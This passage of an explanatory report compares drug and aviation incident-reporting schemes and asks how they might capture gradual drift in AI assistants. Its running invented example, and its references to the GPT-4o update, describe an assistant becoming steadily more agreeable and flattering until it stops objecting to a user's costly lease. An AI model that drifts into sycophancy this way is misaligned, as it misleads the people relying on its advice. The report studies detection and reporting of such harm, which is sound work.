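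AEMS still lacks exposure denominators, and its reports still don't prove causation. Companies' reporting duties are unchanged, although Morgan Lewis notes that FDA changed some of the codes for device reports in May. According to the Association of Immunization Managers, public search results contain little of the narrative or outcome. To read an individual case report, a researcher can send FDA a freedom of information request with the case number. The narrative would probably be the most useful part of a report about a gradual change in someone's behaviour.

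### The Yellow Card

Thalidomide, the sedative that prompted the UK's Yellow Card scheme, went on sale in Britain in April 1958, and its manufacturer promoted it for morning sickness. According to the review from TSO, about 10,000 babies worldwide, more than 500 of them in the UK, were born with malformed limbs before the drug was withdrawn in the UK in December 1961. The manufacturer strongly denied a link when doctors first suspected one.

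On 4 May 1964 Sir Derrick Dunlop, who chaired the new Committee on Safety of Drugs, wrote to every doctor in the country. He asked them to report promptly "any untoward condition" that might be the result of drug treatment, without having to prove that the drug caused it. Dunlop promised confidentiality, and health ministers promised never to use the reports for discipline or for enquiries about prescribing costs. Doctors reported on reply-paid yellow cards, and within the first year they were returning up to 100 a week.

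At first, only doctors and dentists could report to the Yellow Card scheme. It later accepted reports from coroners, pharmacists and nurses, but in the 1980s a working party advised against taking them from patients. The 2004 review rejected that advice because patients might notice things that nobody else would report, and MHRA has accepted their reports since 2005. Carers and parents can report too, so Ruth's brother could report her problem if it were with a medicine. NHS Scotland's *Yellow Card Scheme* (2026) includes "software, apps and artificial intelligence" among the medical devices covered, but a general assistant that gives advice about leases is not a medical device.

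If Carol lived in Leeds, her family doctor could send the report from the practice's own software. One such system, described in Vision Health's *Creating a Yellow Card Report via the Drug Allergy and Intolerance Screen*, copies her age, sex, weight and suspect drug from her medical record. The doctor adds a description and picks an outcome from a fixed list that runs from "recovered" to "fatal". The MHRA has added questions that appear only when an earlier answer makes them relevant. *Heart Diseases*, a ministerial answer to Parliament (Ahmed, 2026), says this should reduce the need for follow-up.

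The MHRA aims to process 90 per cent of first reports within 24 hours and managed 97 per cent in September 2026. Doctors, pharmacists and scientists then assess Carol's report alongside trial data, medical papers and information from other regulators. The MHRA gives each report a reference number so her doctor can add the test results later. If the team finds a new risk, it may take advice from independent experts and publish a warning.

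The scheme has grown. In 2014 MHRA received around 25,000 reports of suspected reactions, about 7 per cent of them directly from patients. In 2024–25 it assessed more than 101,000 reports of side effects and about 56,000 incidents with devices. Cave's *Pharmacists are on the frontline of medicines safety* attributes 48 per cent of reports from January to September 2025 to health professionals, 30 per cent to companies and 22 per cent to patients, parents and carers. An MHRA press release for that November's awareness week calls the public the scheme's largest contributors, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

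### The black triangle

MHRA wants reports of only the serious suspected reactions to an established medicine, including ones that doctors already know about, but of all suspected reactions to a newer medicine, however minor. Since January 1976, an inverted black triangle (▼) has marked the medicines that need this closer attention. According to MHRA's *The Yellow Card scheme*, the symbol now appears in the patient's leaflet with a short explanation and does not mean that the medicine is unsafe. The GMC, which regulates doctors, states in *Good practice in proposing, prescribing, providing and managing medicines and devices* that they must report any suspected reaction to a black triangle product.

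The triangle can return to a familiar drug. NHS Tayside, a Scottish health board, lists a new route of administration and a new group of patients among the possible reasons. An AI company could similarly mark a new memory feature in an assistant that people have used for years, to show users that small complaints are welcome. That might bring in reports of odd or repetitive answers, but Ruth would not send one in May, because she has nothing to complain about.

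### Brand and batch

The drug's name is usually specific enough to identify ordinary tablets such as paracetamol, but not biological medicines, which include vaccines. Manufacturers make these from living cells or organisms, and small differences in the process can change the product. NHS Tayside explains that a biosimilar, a near copy of an existing biological medicine, may not have an identical structure. Two patients whose medicines have the same name may therefore be taking slightly different products.

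Reporting schemes deal with this by recording the brand, which identifies the maker's version, and the batch or lot number, which identifies the production run. MHRA asks for both when the report is about a vaccine. The US rule has fields for the lot number and expiry date of any drug. If nine of ten reports of fever came from one batch that made up a tenth of the supply, investigators would suspect the batch before the vaccine itself. Batch numbers are useful for ordinary tablets too. MHRA credits Yellow Card reports with triggering the recall of a mislabelled batch of paracetamol.

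An assistant's closest equivalent to a batch number is its model version together with the company's standing instructions to the model. These would help investigators trace a change shared by many users, such as the GPT-4o update. They would not fully identify Ruth's assistant, because its stored notes about her are unique to it and keep changing.

### A form for Ruth's assistant

Suppose Ruth reads a newspaper article about flattering chatbots in September, looks back at her conversations and decides to report. The fields below come from the list for individual reports in the eCFR, except for a few that aren't relevant to her case.

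| Field | What Ruth can enter | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Patient's age and sex | Her own | Nothing |
| Outcome | A ten-year lease that the bakery cannot afford | A matching category, since the serious outcomes are all medical |
| Date of the event | Early July, when she signed | A date for the change in the assistant |
| Description | "It agreed with me more and more" | Nothing, if she can reconstruct the story |
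| Standard term for the event | Blank | A term for advice that becomes too agreeable |
| Tests, with dates | Objections in 40 per cent of replies in January and 15 per cent in July | These figures, unless someone keeps and counts the transcripts |
| Product name | The assistant's name | Nothing |
| Dose and frequency | About ten questions a week | The amount of stored material behind each reply |
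| Dates of use | January to September | Nothing |
| Reason for use | Advice on opening a second shop | Nothing |
| Whether the event eased after use stopped | Blank | A period without the assistant |
| Whether it returned after use resumed | Blank | A restart under the same conditions |
| Lot number | The model version, if she can find it | The memory as it stood in each month |
| Other products used at the time | Another chatbot, if she used one | Nothing |
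| Reporter | Ruth, baker | Nothing |

Ruth's report passes the four-part test and would enter the database, but most of its blank fields are ones an analyst would use to connect her case with others.

The date is the hardest part to report, because the assistant did not change suddenly in either January or early July. The form has separate fields for the dates of treatment and the date of the event, which works for Carol because her injections were the same throughout. It has no field for when the product began to change.

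The two questions about stopping and restarting also depend on the product staying the same. Carol's doctors can stop her injections and see whether her liver recovers. Ruth can stop using the assistant, but she will still owe the rent. If she starts using it again with its memory intact, it may keep agreeing with her. If she clears the memory first, she will be testing an assistant closer to the one she had in January than the one she had in July.

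Her report would not be urgent either, because financial loss is not on the list of serious outcomes and the assistant has no approved labelling to show whether the event was unexpected. A company that applied the drug rule literally would put her complaint in its next periodic report. Without a standard term or a useful batch number, it would look like one customer's regret about a business decision.

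Staff might fill some of the gaps by asking Ruth for the conversations, which would at least let someone count the objections. The assistant's memory is harder to recover. MHRA tells people not to throw away or repair a physical device involved in an incident, so that investigators can examine it as it was. Ruth cannot preserve her July assistant in the same way. She could export its notes in September, but by then they would include two months of conversations about how to get out of the lease.

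## How aviation protects people who report their own mistakes

Unlike Carol and Ruth, pilots often risk punishment by reporting, because what they report may be their own mistake. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, who holds a commercial pilot's licence, describes clipping the corner of the controlled airspace around a busy airport while flying in California. Another radio call had drowned out part of the controller's message, and he thought he had permission to enter when the controller had told him to remain clear. Nobody was hurt, but he had broken a rule. He reported it to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA runs for the aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

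### Why the reports go to NASA

The crash of TWA Flight 514 prompted the scheme. The plane hit a mountaintop on its approach to Dulles airport in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), the crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended to 1,800 feet too early. Six weeks before, the United crew had narrowly escaped after the same misunderstanding, but United had warned only its own pilots.

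The FAA first tried to collect such reports itself, in the spring of 1975. According to General Aviation News (2012), no reports came in, because pilots would not admit mistakes to an agency that could take away their licences. That August the FAA arranged for NASA, which studied human error in aviation but had no power over pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA's scheme opened in April 1976 and soon averaged about 400 reports a month.

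The change in who received the reports may not explain all of this difference. The FAA's own scheme ran for less than a year, and supporters of the new one also pushed for strong immunity. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, told AOPA, a pilots' association, that this took a "significant bureaucratic battle".

### What happens to a report

A reporter spends about half an hour filling in a form. The top strip asks for a name, address and telephone numbers, and the rest asks what happened. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes the next steps. Two analysts read each report within five working days. They are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, and NASA does not let them also work for the FAA or an airline. They look first for accidents, crimes and urgent hazards. NASA passes reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities with the reporter's name attached. If the controller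 in Accascina's case had also sent a report, the analysts would have combined the two reports into one record.

An analyst may phone the reporter to clear up details. NASA then removes everything that could identify the reporter or anyone else involved. For example, the record of one drone flight in NASA's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Reports* (2026) gives the date as October 2025, the time as between 6 a.m. and noon, and the airport as "ZZZ". NASA stamps the identification strip with the date and returns it to the reporter as proof of filing. It keeps no copy of the strip and eventually destroys the original report.

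The most informative reports go into a public database. If a report describes a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation that can deal with it, but NASA cannot order a repair. After one alert, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a stretch of pavement for a taxiway in use. NASA also reprints reports in a monthly newsletter, *CALLBACK*. Had this system existed in 1974, an alert about the Dulles approach could have reached other airlines within days of the United crew's escape.

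This way of protecting pilots would make slow changes in AI products harder to follow. Suppose Ruth reported in March that her assistant seemed less critical than before, and reported again in July. Analysts could not link the two reports or phone her to ask what had changed. Dates given only to the month would also make it harder to identify a change that affected many users at once, such as the GPT-4o update, which was released and withdrawn within a week. The MHRA's reference numbers let people add to an earlier report, but only because the agency keeps their details.

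### The terms of the immunity

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), an advisory circular, offers two protections. The first is that the FAA will not ask NASA for reports or use them to punish anyone, except for reports of accidents and crimes. The second applies if the FAA learns of a violation some other way, for example from a controller. It may still find that the person broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend their licence if all of these conditions hold:

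- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a criminal offence, an accident, or an FAA action that reveals a lack of qualification or competence.
- In the five years before the event, the person had not committed a violation that the FAA established in an earlier enforcement action.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when they became aware of it or should have.

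Accascina's mistake would meet the first two conditions. To meet the last, he would need the returned strip, because NASA has no copy. Air traffic controllers have a separate programme with its own terms.

The waiver is valuable because the FAA may well find out about a mistake even if the pilot doesn't report it. A controller can see an aircraft stray across a boundary, for example. A reader commenting on Accascina's article points out that AI has no equivalent, and that the public learns of many failures only when a company chooses to disclose them. A developer has little to gain from immunity if it expects nobody outside the company to notice per-user drift.

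The waiver probably also affects what people report. NASA's drone collection contains 50 records, 32 of them from drone operators. More than 20 of those 32 describe flying in a place or at a height that the rules did not allow, so these operators had a violation to excuse. The other 18 records came from pilots of ordinary aircraft and mostly describe near misses with drones. Most of these pilots reported without having a violation to excuse, which means immunity cannot be the only motive for reporting. NASA picked the records for relevance, so the proportions may not be typical.

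### How many reports, and what they can show

NASA received 11,992 reports in June 2026, according to its *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Airline and air taxi pilots sent 5,792 of them, flight attendants 2,022 and controllers 432. NASA issued 35 alerts that month. By April its reporting scheme had received more than 2.3 million reports.

NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 request to continue the scheme, projects about 126,000 ASRS reports a year at a cost of roughly $3 million. It credits the steady supply of reports to people's ability to report directly to NASA instead of to an employer or regulator. Yet about 107,000 of those reports, or 85 per cent, would come from airlines forwarding what their staff had already reported internally. Independence may have been essential in 1976, but most reporters now seem willing to tell their employer first. They may trust the airline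 programmes for other reasons, and Wei and Heim note that labour unions help to run some of them.

Like the FDA, NASA warns users of its data that the number of reports on a topic cannot show how common the problem is. It receives several thousand reports a year of aircraft straying from their assigned altitude, which might be more than half of all such events or only a small fraction. Near misses might also seem concentrated in one area because pilots there know the reporting scheme better. A few kinds of event are exceptions. For example, Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91 per cent of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft get reported.

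NASA treats its counts as a minimum. If 881 people report straying off course, it concludes that at least 881 such events occurred. NASA does not investigate the reports, so this assumes they are accurate. The assumption is fairly safe for a pilot, who can compare an altimeter reading with an assigned altitude. It would be much less safe for complaints that an assistant had become too agreeable, because the user's questions may have changed rather than the assistant.

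NASA considers the written accounts more valuable than the counts, and anyone can read the accounts it selects for the database. This access is more useful for studying a gradual change in behaviour than AEMS, whose public searches show little of the narrative.

### Britain's smaller scheme

The UK has had a confidential reporting scheme, CHIRP, since 1982. The aviation regulator, the CAA, describes it in *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme* as an independent charity for people who feel unable to report to their employer or to the regulator.

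| | ASRS | CHIRP's aviation programme |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver | NASA, a government agency | A charity |
| Funding | FAA | Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) |
| Reports a year | About 126,000 | 477 in 2024–25 |
| Protection | Confidentiality and a conditional waiver of penalties | Confidentiality |
| After a report | Alerts to organisations that can act | Individual follow-up, if the reporter agrees |

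CHIRP normally rejects anonymous reports because it cannot check them. According to CHIRP's *Aviation Programme*, it shares a concern with outsiders only if the reporter agrees, and it removes identifying details. This arrangement lets staff pursue a case for months and tell the reporter what happened. In 2024–25 they raised 69 aviation reports with companies or regulators. With so few reports, CHIRP can give each one more attention than NASA could. CHIRP's *Aviation Programme Report for FY2023-24* (2024) lists the equivalent of 2.2 full-time aviation staff, supported by boards of volunteer experts.

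CHIRP's figures are no easier to interpret than NASA's. CHIRP's *Annual Report 2024/25* (2025) shows that reports from flight crew fell from 98 to 52 in a year, and the charity does not yet know whether to be worried or reassured. Cabin crew sent 354 of the 477 reports.

Many of the problems that crews report to CHIRP are gradual, such as fatigue, badly designed rosters and pressure to keep to schedule. CHIRP warns that such pressure can lead people to take short cuts until departures from procedure become normal, which is a kind of behavioural drift. Crews can report this drift because they have written procedures and limits on working hours to compare it with, and colleagues who work under the same conditions. Ruth has no written standard for how often her assistant should object, and nobody else uses her assistant.

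### Learning and accountability

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting schemes in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They distinguished learning (using past incidents to prevent future ones) from accountability (making those responsible correct the harm or face a penalty). They found that few schemes pursue both goals, because the two tend to require opposite designs.

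A scheme for learning needs people to volunteer their mistakes, so it works best if the receiver cannot punish them and keeps their names secret. A scheme for accountability usually relies on mandatory reports to a regulator, which needs to know who was responsible. If the FAA could use ASRS reports to fine pilots, pilots would stop sending them. But with only anonymous reports, the FAA could not deal with a reckless pilot. Wei and Heim suggest running separate schemes, as aviation does. People must still report accidents through the official channels, and *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021) states that ASRS is neither an enforcement system nor a whistleblowing one.

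Separation can leave a known hazard in place. Connell explains in *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* that ASRS does not monitor or demand corrective action, because even a perception of bias could discourage people from reporting. In a report that NASA reprinted in August 2026, a controller begged for a review of an approach to Teterboro airport, near New York, where a jet had nearly collided with a small aircraft. The controller wrote that "controllers have been screaming about this for years."

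Accountability can also reduce harm. Wei and Heim cite a study that found laws requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by 10.1 per cent on average. The researcher's figures cannot show why, but companies may have become more careful.

The conflict between the two goals mainly affects people who could get into trouble. Ruth would be complaining about a company's product, and she might be more willing to report if a regulator could act against the company. Wei and Heim say that schemes in which the public or product users report to regulators have improved product safety, especially where the regulator can take enforcement action. There is therefore less reason to keep the regulator out of a scheme for AI users than out of ASRS.

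### Why copying ASRS is difficult

The US rail regulator set up a similar scheme, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Railway workers' protection depends on an agreement between their employer and the regulator, so having a trusted organisation receive the reports was not enough to make the scheme work across the industry.

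Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would join more readily. Developers compete with one another and have been reluctant to share technical information. Their staff have almost no unions to help run a scheme, and the harms occur in many industries. Close ties between developers and the government could also lead regulators to favour the companies.

The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, has proposed a Shared AI Findings Exchange for reporting AI failures, mainly in security. Accascina supports the idea but objects that it has no equivalent of NASA. Participating organisations would run the exchange, with governments as "non-controlling observers". He wants public institutions to help design it and the lessons to be public even if the reports are confidential.

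### Who would use such a scheme for AI

Developers' staff are the closest match to pilots. They have relevant training, they can see problems before anyone is harmed, and they may fear for their jobs if they speak up. An outside scheme like CHIRP would have given the OpenAI testers who had doubts about the GPT-4o update another place to report their concerns.

Staff may also be able to see per-user drift that no single user can see. An engineer who compared many accounts and found that assistants with six months of memory objected less often could describe thousands of cases like Ruth's in one report. A waiver like the FAA's would do little for this engineer, who has more to fear from the employer than from a regulator. Confidentiality would help more, but it is hard to provide if only five people have seen the analysis.

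The waiver would suit professionals who use AI in their work. For example, a financial adviser's AI assistant might gradually stop mentioning the risks of certain investments. The adviser might pass several of its recommendations to clients before noticing, and then worry about losing their licence. Under terms like the FAA's, the adviser could report the problem and avoid suspension, provided that no client had yet suffered the equivalent of an accident, which would reward people for reporting drift early.

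The other terms would need changing. Users almost never cause an assistant to drift on purpose, so requiring the mistake to be inadvertent would exclude hardly anyone. The ten-day limit would be harder to apply, because the date during those months when the adviser "should have been aware" of the problem is unknown. Extending the waiver to AI companies would be more controversial. The reader who commented on Accascina's article doubts that lawmakers or voters would accept it, and some governments already require developers to report serious incidents.

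Ruth has no licence to lose and has broken no rule, so immunity would not help her. For most of the year she also likes what the assistant is doing. Once she realises what has happened, embarrassment is more likely to stop her, because she would have to tell a stranger that flattery helped persuade her to sign a ten-year lease. Confidentiality could ease that worry, but her report would be hard to anonymise. An analyst can replace an airport's name with "ZZZ" and leave a misheard clearance intact, but removing the bakery, the oven loan and the second shop would leave very little of Ruth's story.

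She might not approach an independent agency anyway. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product reported it to the retailer or service provider, 26 per cent to the manufacturer and 10 per cent to a government agency. A reporting button inside the assistant would probably reach more users, and the company could forward their reports to an independent receiver, as airlines forward reports to NASA.

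Some of what ASRS does after receiving a report would still help users. An analyst could phone Ruth promptly, before the assistant's memory changed further. If her brother had also reported, the analyst could compare his account of her behaviour with her account of the assistant's.

The bulletins might help most, because they could reach people who have not noticed anything wrong. A short bulletin that described an assistant gradually ceasing to object, and advised readers to compare their own assistant's old answers with its recent ones, could prompt Ruth to check in May, before she signs the lease. But people read *CALLBACK* more than 1.5 million times a year because flying is their job or hobby. Ruth is unlikely to subscribe to a newsletter about AI safety, so the warning would have to appear in the assistant itself.

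## Why most harms are never reported

Doctors and patients never report most of the harm that medicines do. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries, put the median under-reporting rate at 94 per cent, which means that about six of every 100 adverse reactions that researchers found had reached a reporting scheme.

The under-reporting rate is the share of events found by intensive checking that never reached the reporting scheme. Suppose researchers read the notes of every patient on a hospital ward for three months and find 50 adverse drug reactions. They search the regulator's database for these cases and find three, so the under-reporting rate is 94 per cent.

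The checkers' count can be too low or too high. They count only the reactions they recognise, so if they miss a kind of harm that doctors and patients also miss, the true rate is higher than their figure. They may also count minor, familiar reactions that a reporting scheme does not ask for. The Yellow Card scheme asks for only serious reactions to established medicines, so a doctor who does not report a patient's mild nausea from such a medicine is following the rules.

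Serious reactions were reported only somewhat more often. In five studies of general practice, the median under-reporting rate was 95 per cent for all reactions and 80 per cent for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median for serious reactions was 95 per cent. In nineteen studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs, which should be among the easiest to recognise, it was 85 per cent.

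In the middle half of the studies, under-reporting rates ranged from 82 to 98 per cent, which means that schemes received between 2 and 18 per cent of reactions, a ninefold difference.

Later work has not changed the estimates much. In *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) repeat earlier papers' estimate that 6 to 10 per cent of reactions get reported. To calculate a comparable rate for per-user drift, somebody would first have to check intensively for it, for example by reading six months of conversations from 1,000 accounts.

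### Why bird strikes do better

Reporting can be much more complete than this. The FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025) gives the source of the 91 per cent figure that Wei and Heim cite, which is the estimated share of strikes reported for commercial aircraft at airports certified for passenger service from 2009 to 2013. For strikes that damaged the aircraft, the estimate was 93 per cent.

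A bird strike happens at one moment and often leaves a dent or a carcass, and a carcass on the runway makes the cause obvious. Some people inspect runways and aircraft as part of their job. Airport operations staff filed 63 per cent of the 2024 reports, including reports of carcasses they had found, while pilots filed 18 per cent and air traffic controllers 10 per cent. Air traffic staff must report every bird strike they learn of. If the pilot forgets, somebody else may well report the same strike, and in 2024 the FAA received more than one type of report for 16 per cent of strikes. Wei and Heim note that at least ten systems besides the main one feed the database. People are probably also more willing to report a bird strike because doing so rarely means admitting a mistake.

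Reporting is less complete where fewer of these conditions hold. The FAA says it is lower at airports used mainly by private and business aircraft. AIN (2015), an aviation news outlet, puts the reporting rate at 47 per cent for all civil aviation in the same years. Both estimates come from Richard Dolbeer, a government adviser on wildlife hazards. They are compatible if commercial aircraft accounted for 85 per cent of reported strikes, as they did in 2024, and everyone else reported about one strike in eight. But that would mean private aircraft hit more animals than airliners did, so the two estimates may also be based on different definitions of a strike.

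Ruth's lease, like a dead gull, is easy to see and date, but it doesn't show that the assistant was involved. The drift that led to it wasn't noticeable on any particular day, and nobody is responsible for inspecting her account.

### The reasons health professionals give

In 1976 the British doctor William Inman proposed reasons why doctors fail to report, which became known as the "seven deadly sins". García-Abeijon and colleagues sorted the findings of 65 papers from 36 countries into an expanded version of his list. The table shows the most common reasons and also includes lack of feedback.

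| Reason | What it covers | Papers that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Not recognising a reaction, or not knowing what, where or how to report | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| Lethargy | Lack of time or interest, forgetting, putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Complacency | Believing that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Diffidence | Fear of looking foolish for reporting a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
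| Insecurity | Believing that it is nearly impossible to know whether the drug was responsible | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form | Having no reporting form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| Legal fears | Fear of involvement in a lawsuit | 29.2% | 19.5% |
| Indifference | Believing that one case adds nothing to medical knowledge | 27.7% | 23.5% |
| No feedback | Hearing nothing after earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

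The share of papers that mention a reason partly reflects which questions the researchers asked. Only six papers mention lack of feedback, but in those papers nearly three in ten respondents gave it as a reason. Respondents cited a missing form almost as often as ignorance, although only a third of the papers mention missing forms. Age, sex and profession seemed to make little difference.

Response rates in these surveys ranged from 16.4 to 100 per cent, and none of the papers described the people who did not answer. A doctor who is too busy to report a reaction is probably also too busy to fill in a questionnaire, so lethargy may be more common than the surveys found. Respondents can also explain only the cases they remember noticing, so the surveys reveal more about why people don't report suspected reactions than about why reactions go unsuspected.

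Most of the reasons also apply to AI users. Ruth may assume that a large company would not sell an assistant that gives bad advice (complacency). If she becomes suspicious, she cannot be sure that better advice would have stopped her from signing (insecurity).

### What raises reporting

Cochrane, an organisation that reviews evidence on health care, has assessed attempts to improve reporting. Its review, *Improving adverse drug event reporting by healthcare professionals* (Shalviri, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2024), found 15 studies with about 62,000 participants, all in large hospitals in high-income countries.

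The best-supported remedy was a training session combined with a reminder card and a reporting form. In five studies, health professionals who received this package sent three times as many reports as those who did not (95 per cent confidence interval 1.53 to 5.90). Reports of unexpected reactions rose 4.7-fold and reports about new drugs 8.7-fold, although the figure for new drugs comes from only two studies. These are the most useful reports to a regulator, so the package did more than add reports of familiar side effects.

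In one study, adding questions about adverse reactions to the discharge form that hospital staff complete roughly doubled reporting. The reviewers rated the evidence for both remedies as low certainty, so the true effects could be substantially different.

The evidence was too weak to tell whether the other interventions worked, including letters and emails, financial incentives combined with new regulations, and a link to the reporting form in patients' electronic records. The uncertainty about the link is relevant to AI, because a link or button is the easiest thing for a company to add to an assistant. None of the 15 studies counted false reports, so it is also unclear how much of any increase in reporting came from them.

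If a scheme receives reports of 6 per cent of adverse reactions and training triples that to 18 per cent, 82 per cent will still go unreported. García-Abeijon and colleagues add that the gains from training shrink over time, so hospitals would have to repeat it. A company with hundreds of millions of users can't train them in person, though it could occasionally show them a short notice.

### From 1,000 harmed users to nine reports

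Suppose, as an invented example, that an assistant harms 1,000 users. Of these, 300 notice the harm, and 150 of those suspect the assistant. Only 30 of the users who suspect it know where to report the harm, and nine of them do so.

| Link | Share who pass | Users left | Reports if this share doubles | Reports if everyone passes this link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the harm | 30% | 300 | 18 | 30 |
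| Suspect the assistant | 50% | 150 | 18 | 18 |
| Know where to report | 20% | 30 | 18 | 45 |
| Bother to report | 30% | 9 | 18 | 30 |

Doubling any one share doubles the number of reports, because the four shares are multiplied together. The shares differ only in how much they can increase. Half of the users who notice the harm already suspect the assistant, so raising that share can at most double the total, while telling everyone where to report would raise it fivefold. Doubling all four shares would produce 144 reports.

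Slow drift mainly affects the first two links. Users have no sudden change to notice, and by the time the harm is obvious, they have other explanations for it, such as bad luck or their own poor judgement. Suppose only 3 per cent of the 1,000 users notice and 10 per cent of those suspect the assistant. That leaves three people, and if the last two shares stay the same, the scheme receives about one report for every 5,600 harmed users.

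The usual remedies would achieve very little in the drift example. Even if every user who suspected the assistant knew where to report and did so, there would be only three reports, compared with 150 in the original example.

In practice, the links depend on each other more than this arithmetic assumes. People who suffer the worst harm are probably more likely both to notice it and to report it, so more of the serious cases would be reported. A warning that describes the drift could also strengthen several links at once by giving users something to look for, a cause to suspect and an address to write to.

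### How users of mental health apps see harm

The MHRA commissioned research on a closely related problem. Humphreys, Gill and Ahmad (2025), in *Digital Mental Health Technology*, held 30 focus groups and interviewed 30 professionals, such as family doctors, therapists and social workers. The 200 participants discussed products such as mood trackers, sleep exercises and self-diagnosis tests. The researchers assumed that people go through four stages before reporting harm, similar to the links above. They must understand that the product could cause harm, recognise when it may be doing so, know of a way to report it, and feel confident and motivated enough to make the report.

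Many people did not reach the first stage. Most participants thought the apps had little effect, good or bad. One family doctor said, "Until today, it never entered my head that an app could cause problems."

Recognising harm was also difficult. Participants said that people struggle to track their own mood "from the inside", and that mood also varies with work and relationships. They had much more confidence in health professionals to spot a problem. Some worried that an AI product that learns from its user could amplify the user's negative beliefs and feed them back. They thought a person in this loop would be unlikely to recognise it, seek help or report it. Ruth's case is similar, but the participants were imagining a risk, so their concern is not evidence of how often it occurs.

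People who did recognise a problem would mostly uninstall the app and say nothing. The researchers asked participants to imagine that bad advice from a fitness app had led to a serious back injury. Many said they would blame themselves for misusing the app or for trusting it. One participant did not feel entitled to complain about anything free. If users of an assistant with memory reacted the same way, they might delete their accounts, along with the records an investigator would need. By contrast, most of the teenagers who had experienced harm online kept using the same apps, and some who had deleted them later reinstalled them.

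It is less clear how much it matters that people don't know where to report. Earlier research by the same firm found that only 14 per cent of the public felt they knew even a little about the Yellow Card scheme, and no participant in this study thought of it unprompted as a place to report an app. Humphreys and colleagues say in one chapter that this is not a major barrier, because people who want to complain will find out how, but their conclusions list not knowing how among the main reasons people don't report. Perhaps people are confident they could find out where to report but rarely care enough to look.

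Participants said they would be more likely to act after a financial loss, which might apply to Ruth. But people who complain often want compensation or help for themselves. The Yellow Card scheme offers neither, so a scheme modelled on it would not get her out of the lease.

The participants had several ideas for improving reporting:

- a short, plain notice about possible harms when someone first uses the app
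- one place in the app for both praise and complaints, with serious complaints passed on to the Yellow Card scheme
- regular questions about how things are going
- a request for feedback when someone cancels or uninstalls
- monitoring for worrying patterns of use, with the user's consent
- an invitation to ask a friend or relative to help judge whether the app is doing any good

Some of these would work better than others for slow drift. If the assistant asked Ruth in May how things were going, she would probably give it a high rating. Her brother might answer differently, and his second-hand report would not depend on her noticing anything. Doctors and therapists could also help, since participants in the study said they would tell one about a bad app if that person had recommended it. That may not help in Ruth's case, because she found her assistant by herself.

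All of this shows what people expect to do, which may not match what they actually do. The participants also mostly discussed apps with one clear purpose. A person who downloads a sleep app can at least ask whether they are sleeping better, but users of a general assistant have no equivalent test.

### Do people notice slow change, and do they mind it?

There is little direct evidence on whether people notice an assistant becoming more agreeable over several months. The Google DeepMind trial lasted only five days, and its participants were not asked to detect a change in the chatbot.

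Even an attentive user would probably find a slow change hard to notice. Suppose Ruth tallies objections and compares each four-week period with the one before. She would expect about 15 objections in her first 40 replies and about 14 in the next 40. Chance would typically move the difference between the two counts by about four either way, so she couldn't distinguish the expected drop from chance. Comparing her latest replies with her first ones would work much better, but she would need to keep the January figures and have a reason to return to them.

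Users may not mind a sycophantic assistant. People in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' datasets tended to prefer the more agreeable response, sometimes only slightly, and users in OpenAI's small trial liked the sycophantic GPT-4o. These results come from single choices and short trials, so they may not predict how someone feels after six months with the same assistant.

A strong preference for flattery isn't necessary to keep people from reporting. It is enough that users don't dislike the change.

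### When the reporting rate itself changes

A low reporting rate delays the discovery of a problem, but if the rate stays constant, analysts can still follow trends without knowing the total number of harms. For example, if users always report nine harms in every 1,000, twice as many reports mean roughly twice as many harms.

A change in the reporting rate can reverse the apparent trend. Suppose an assistant harms 100,000 people in one year and users report 0.9 per cent of the cases, producing 900 reports. The next year, the company partly fixes the fault, so only 80,000 people are harmed. It also adds a reporting button, which doubles the reporting rate to 1.8 per cent. The company now receives 1,440 reports, an increase of 60 per cent, although the harm has fallen by a fifth. A training campaign like those in the Cochrane review could triple reports without any change in the product. As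 the campaign's effect faded, the problem would seem to go away. Press coverage can have a similar effect.

Something similar happened with bird strikes. At certificated airports, reported strikes rose from 12.7 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2000 to 41.3 in 2024, but strikes that caused damage hardly changed, rising from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 to 0.27 kilograms. The FAA concludes that people have become better at reporting strikes on small birds, which rarely damage an aircraft. It could tell because it had data on damage and body weight to check the raw count against. According to AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase*, Dolbeer considered voluntary reporting good enough to track national trends. Even so, he estimated that the share of strikes reported rose from 42 per cent in 2004–2008 to 47 per cent in 2009–2013,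 which would raise the count by about 12 per cent even if the number of strikes stayed the same.

Reporting rates also differ between products, which can make comparisons misleading. Suppose two assistants have the same number of users. The first harms 10,000 people, and 3 per cent of them report it through a prominent button. The second harms 30,000, but its form is hard to find and only 0.5 per cent report. The first assistant receives 300 reports and the second 150, even though the second harmed three times as many people. Ranking products by raw counts would therefore penalise companies that make it easy to complain.

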